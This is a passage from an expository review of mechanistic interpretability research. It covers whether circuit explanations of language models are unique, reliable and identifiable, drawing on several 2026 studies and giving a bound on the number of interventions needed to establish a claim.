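Some of these explanations may differ only in unimportant ways. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task that requires copying an earlier word. The circuits looked different for common and rare words, but a circuit found with rare words generally worked for common ones too. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

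Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, argues that such differences are not always harmless. Mahale analysed GPT-2 small, an older language model, on the name-completion task, using thousands of combinations of settings taken from published methods. In 73% of cases, two randomly chosen combinations led to different descriptions of how the model worked. The most common description located the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common in late ones. The circuits' behaviour was almost uncorrelated, so they were not interchangeable. The studies are compatible, since Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, whereas Mahale changed the method. Mahale's result covers only one model and one task, but it shows that an analyst's choices can affect the explanation as much as the network does.

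One way to make explanations more reliable is to keep only the parts that do not depend on a few examples. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) repeats the search for a circuit on many random subsets of the examples and keeps the components that the search selects consistently. This guarantees, with high confidence, that these components would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced a few examples. The resulting circuits were smaller and often more accurate on unfamiliar images. But a circuit can pass this test without being the only valid one, because the search may always pick the same circuit when a network contains two valid ones.

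Another approach is to make narrower claims. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate how many interventions are needed to establish a claim about a network's mechanism. Let D* be the average evidence that each intervention provides, in the best design, against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false. If the risk of a false claim must be at most α, the average number of interventions is at least:

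ln(1/α)/D*

With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, about 300 interventions are needed. If D* is zero, no number of interventions is enough, because some mechanism that contradicts the claim would produce exactly the same results. This is the identifiability problem again, applied to mechanisms.

Recording a model's internal activity can help distinguish it from another model that behaves identically. In an example from He and colleagues, two small networks produce the same outputs, but only one has feedback loops between its units. If we can only set the input and read the output, D* is zero. But recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials.

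They then tested 223 claims about language models with up to 7.6 billion weights and established 220 of them. A typical claim was that some set of at most three components carries the information needed for a task. Several sets can satisfy such a claim at once, so it doesn't require a unique explanation and avoids the problem that Méloux and colleagues found. It is also much less informative than a full account of the algorithm.

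Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control what a network does. This resembles van Fraassen's view that a theory need only be empirically adequate. The standard is reasonable for someone who wants to correct a network's answers to familiar questions, since any explanation that has passed the relevant interventions is enough for that purpose. It gives less assurance about new kinds of cases, where two explanations that passed the same interventions may predict different behaviour.
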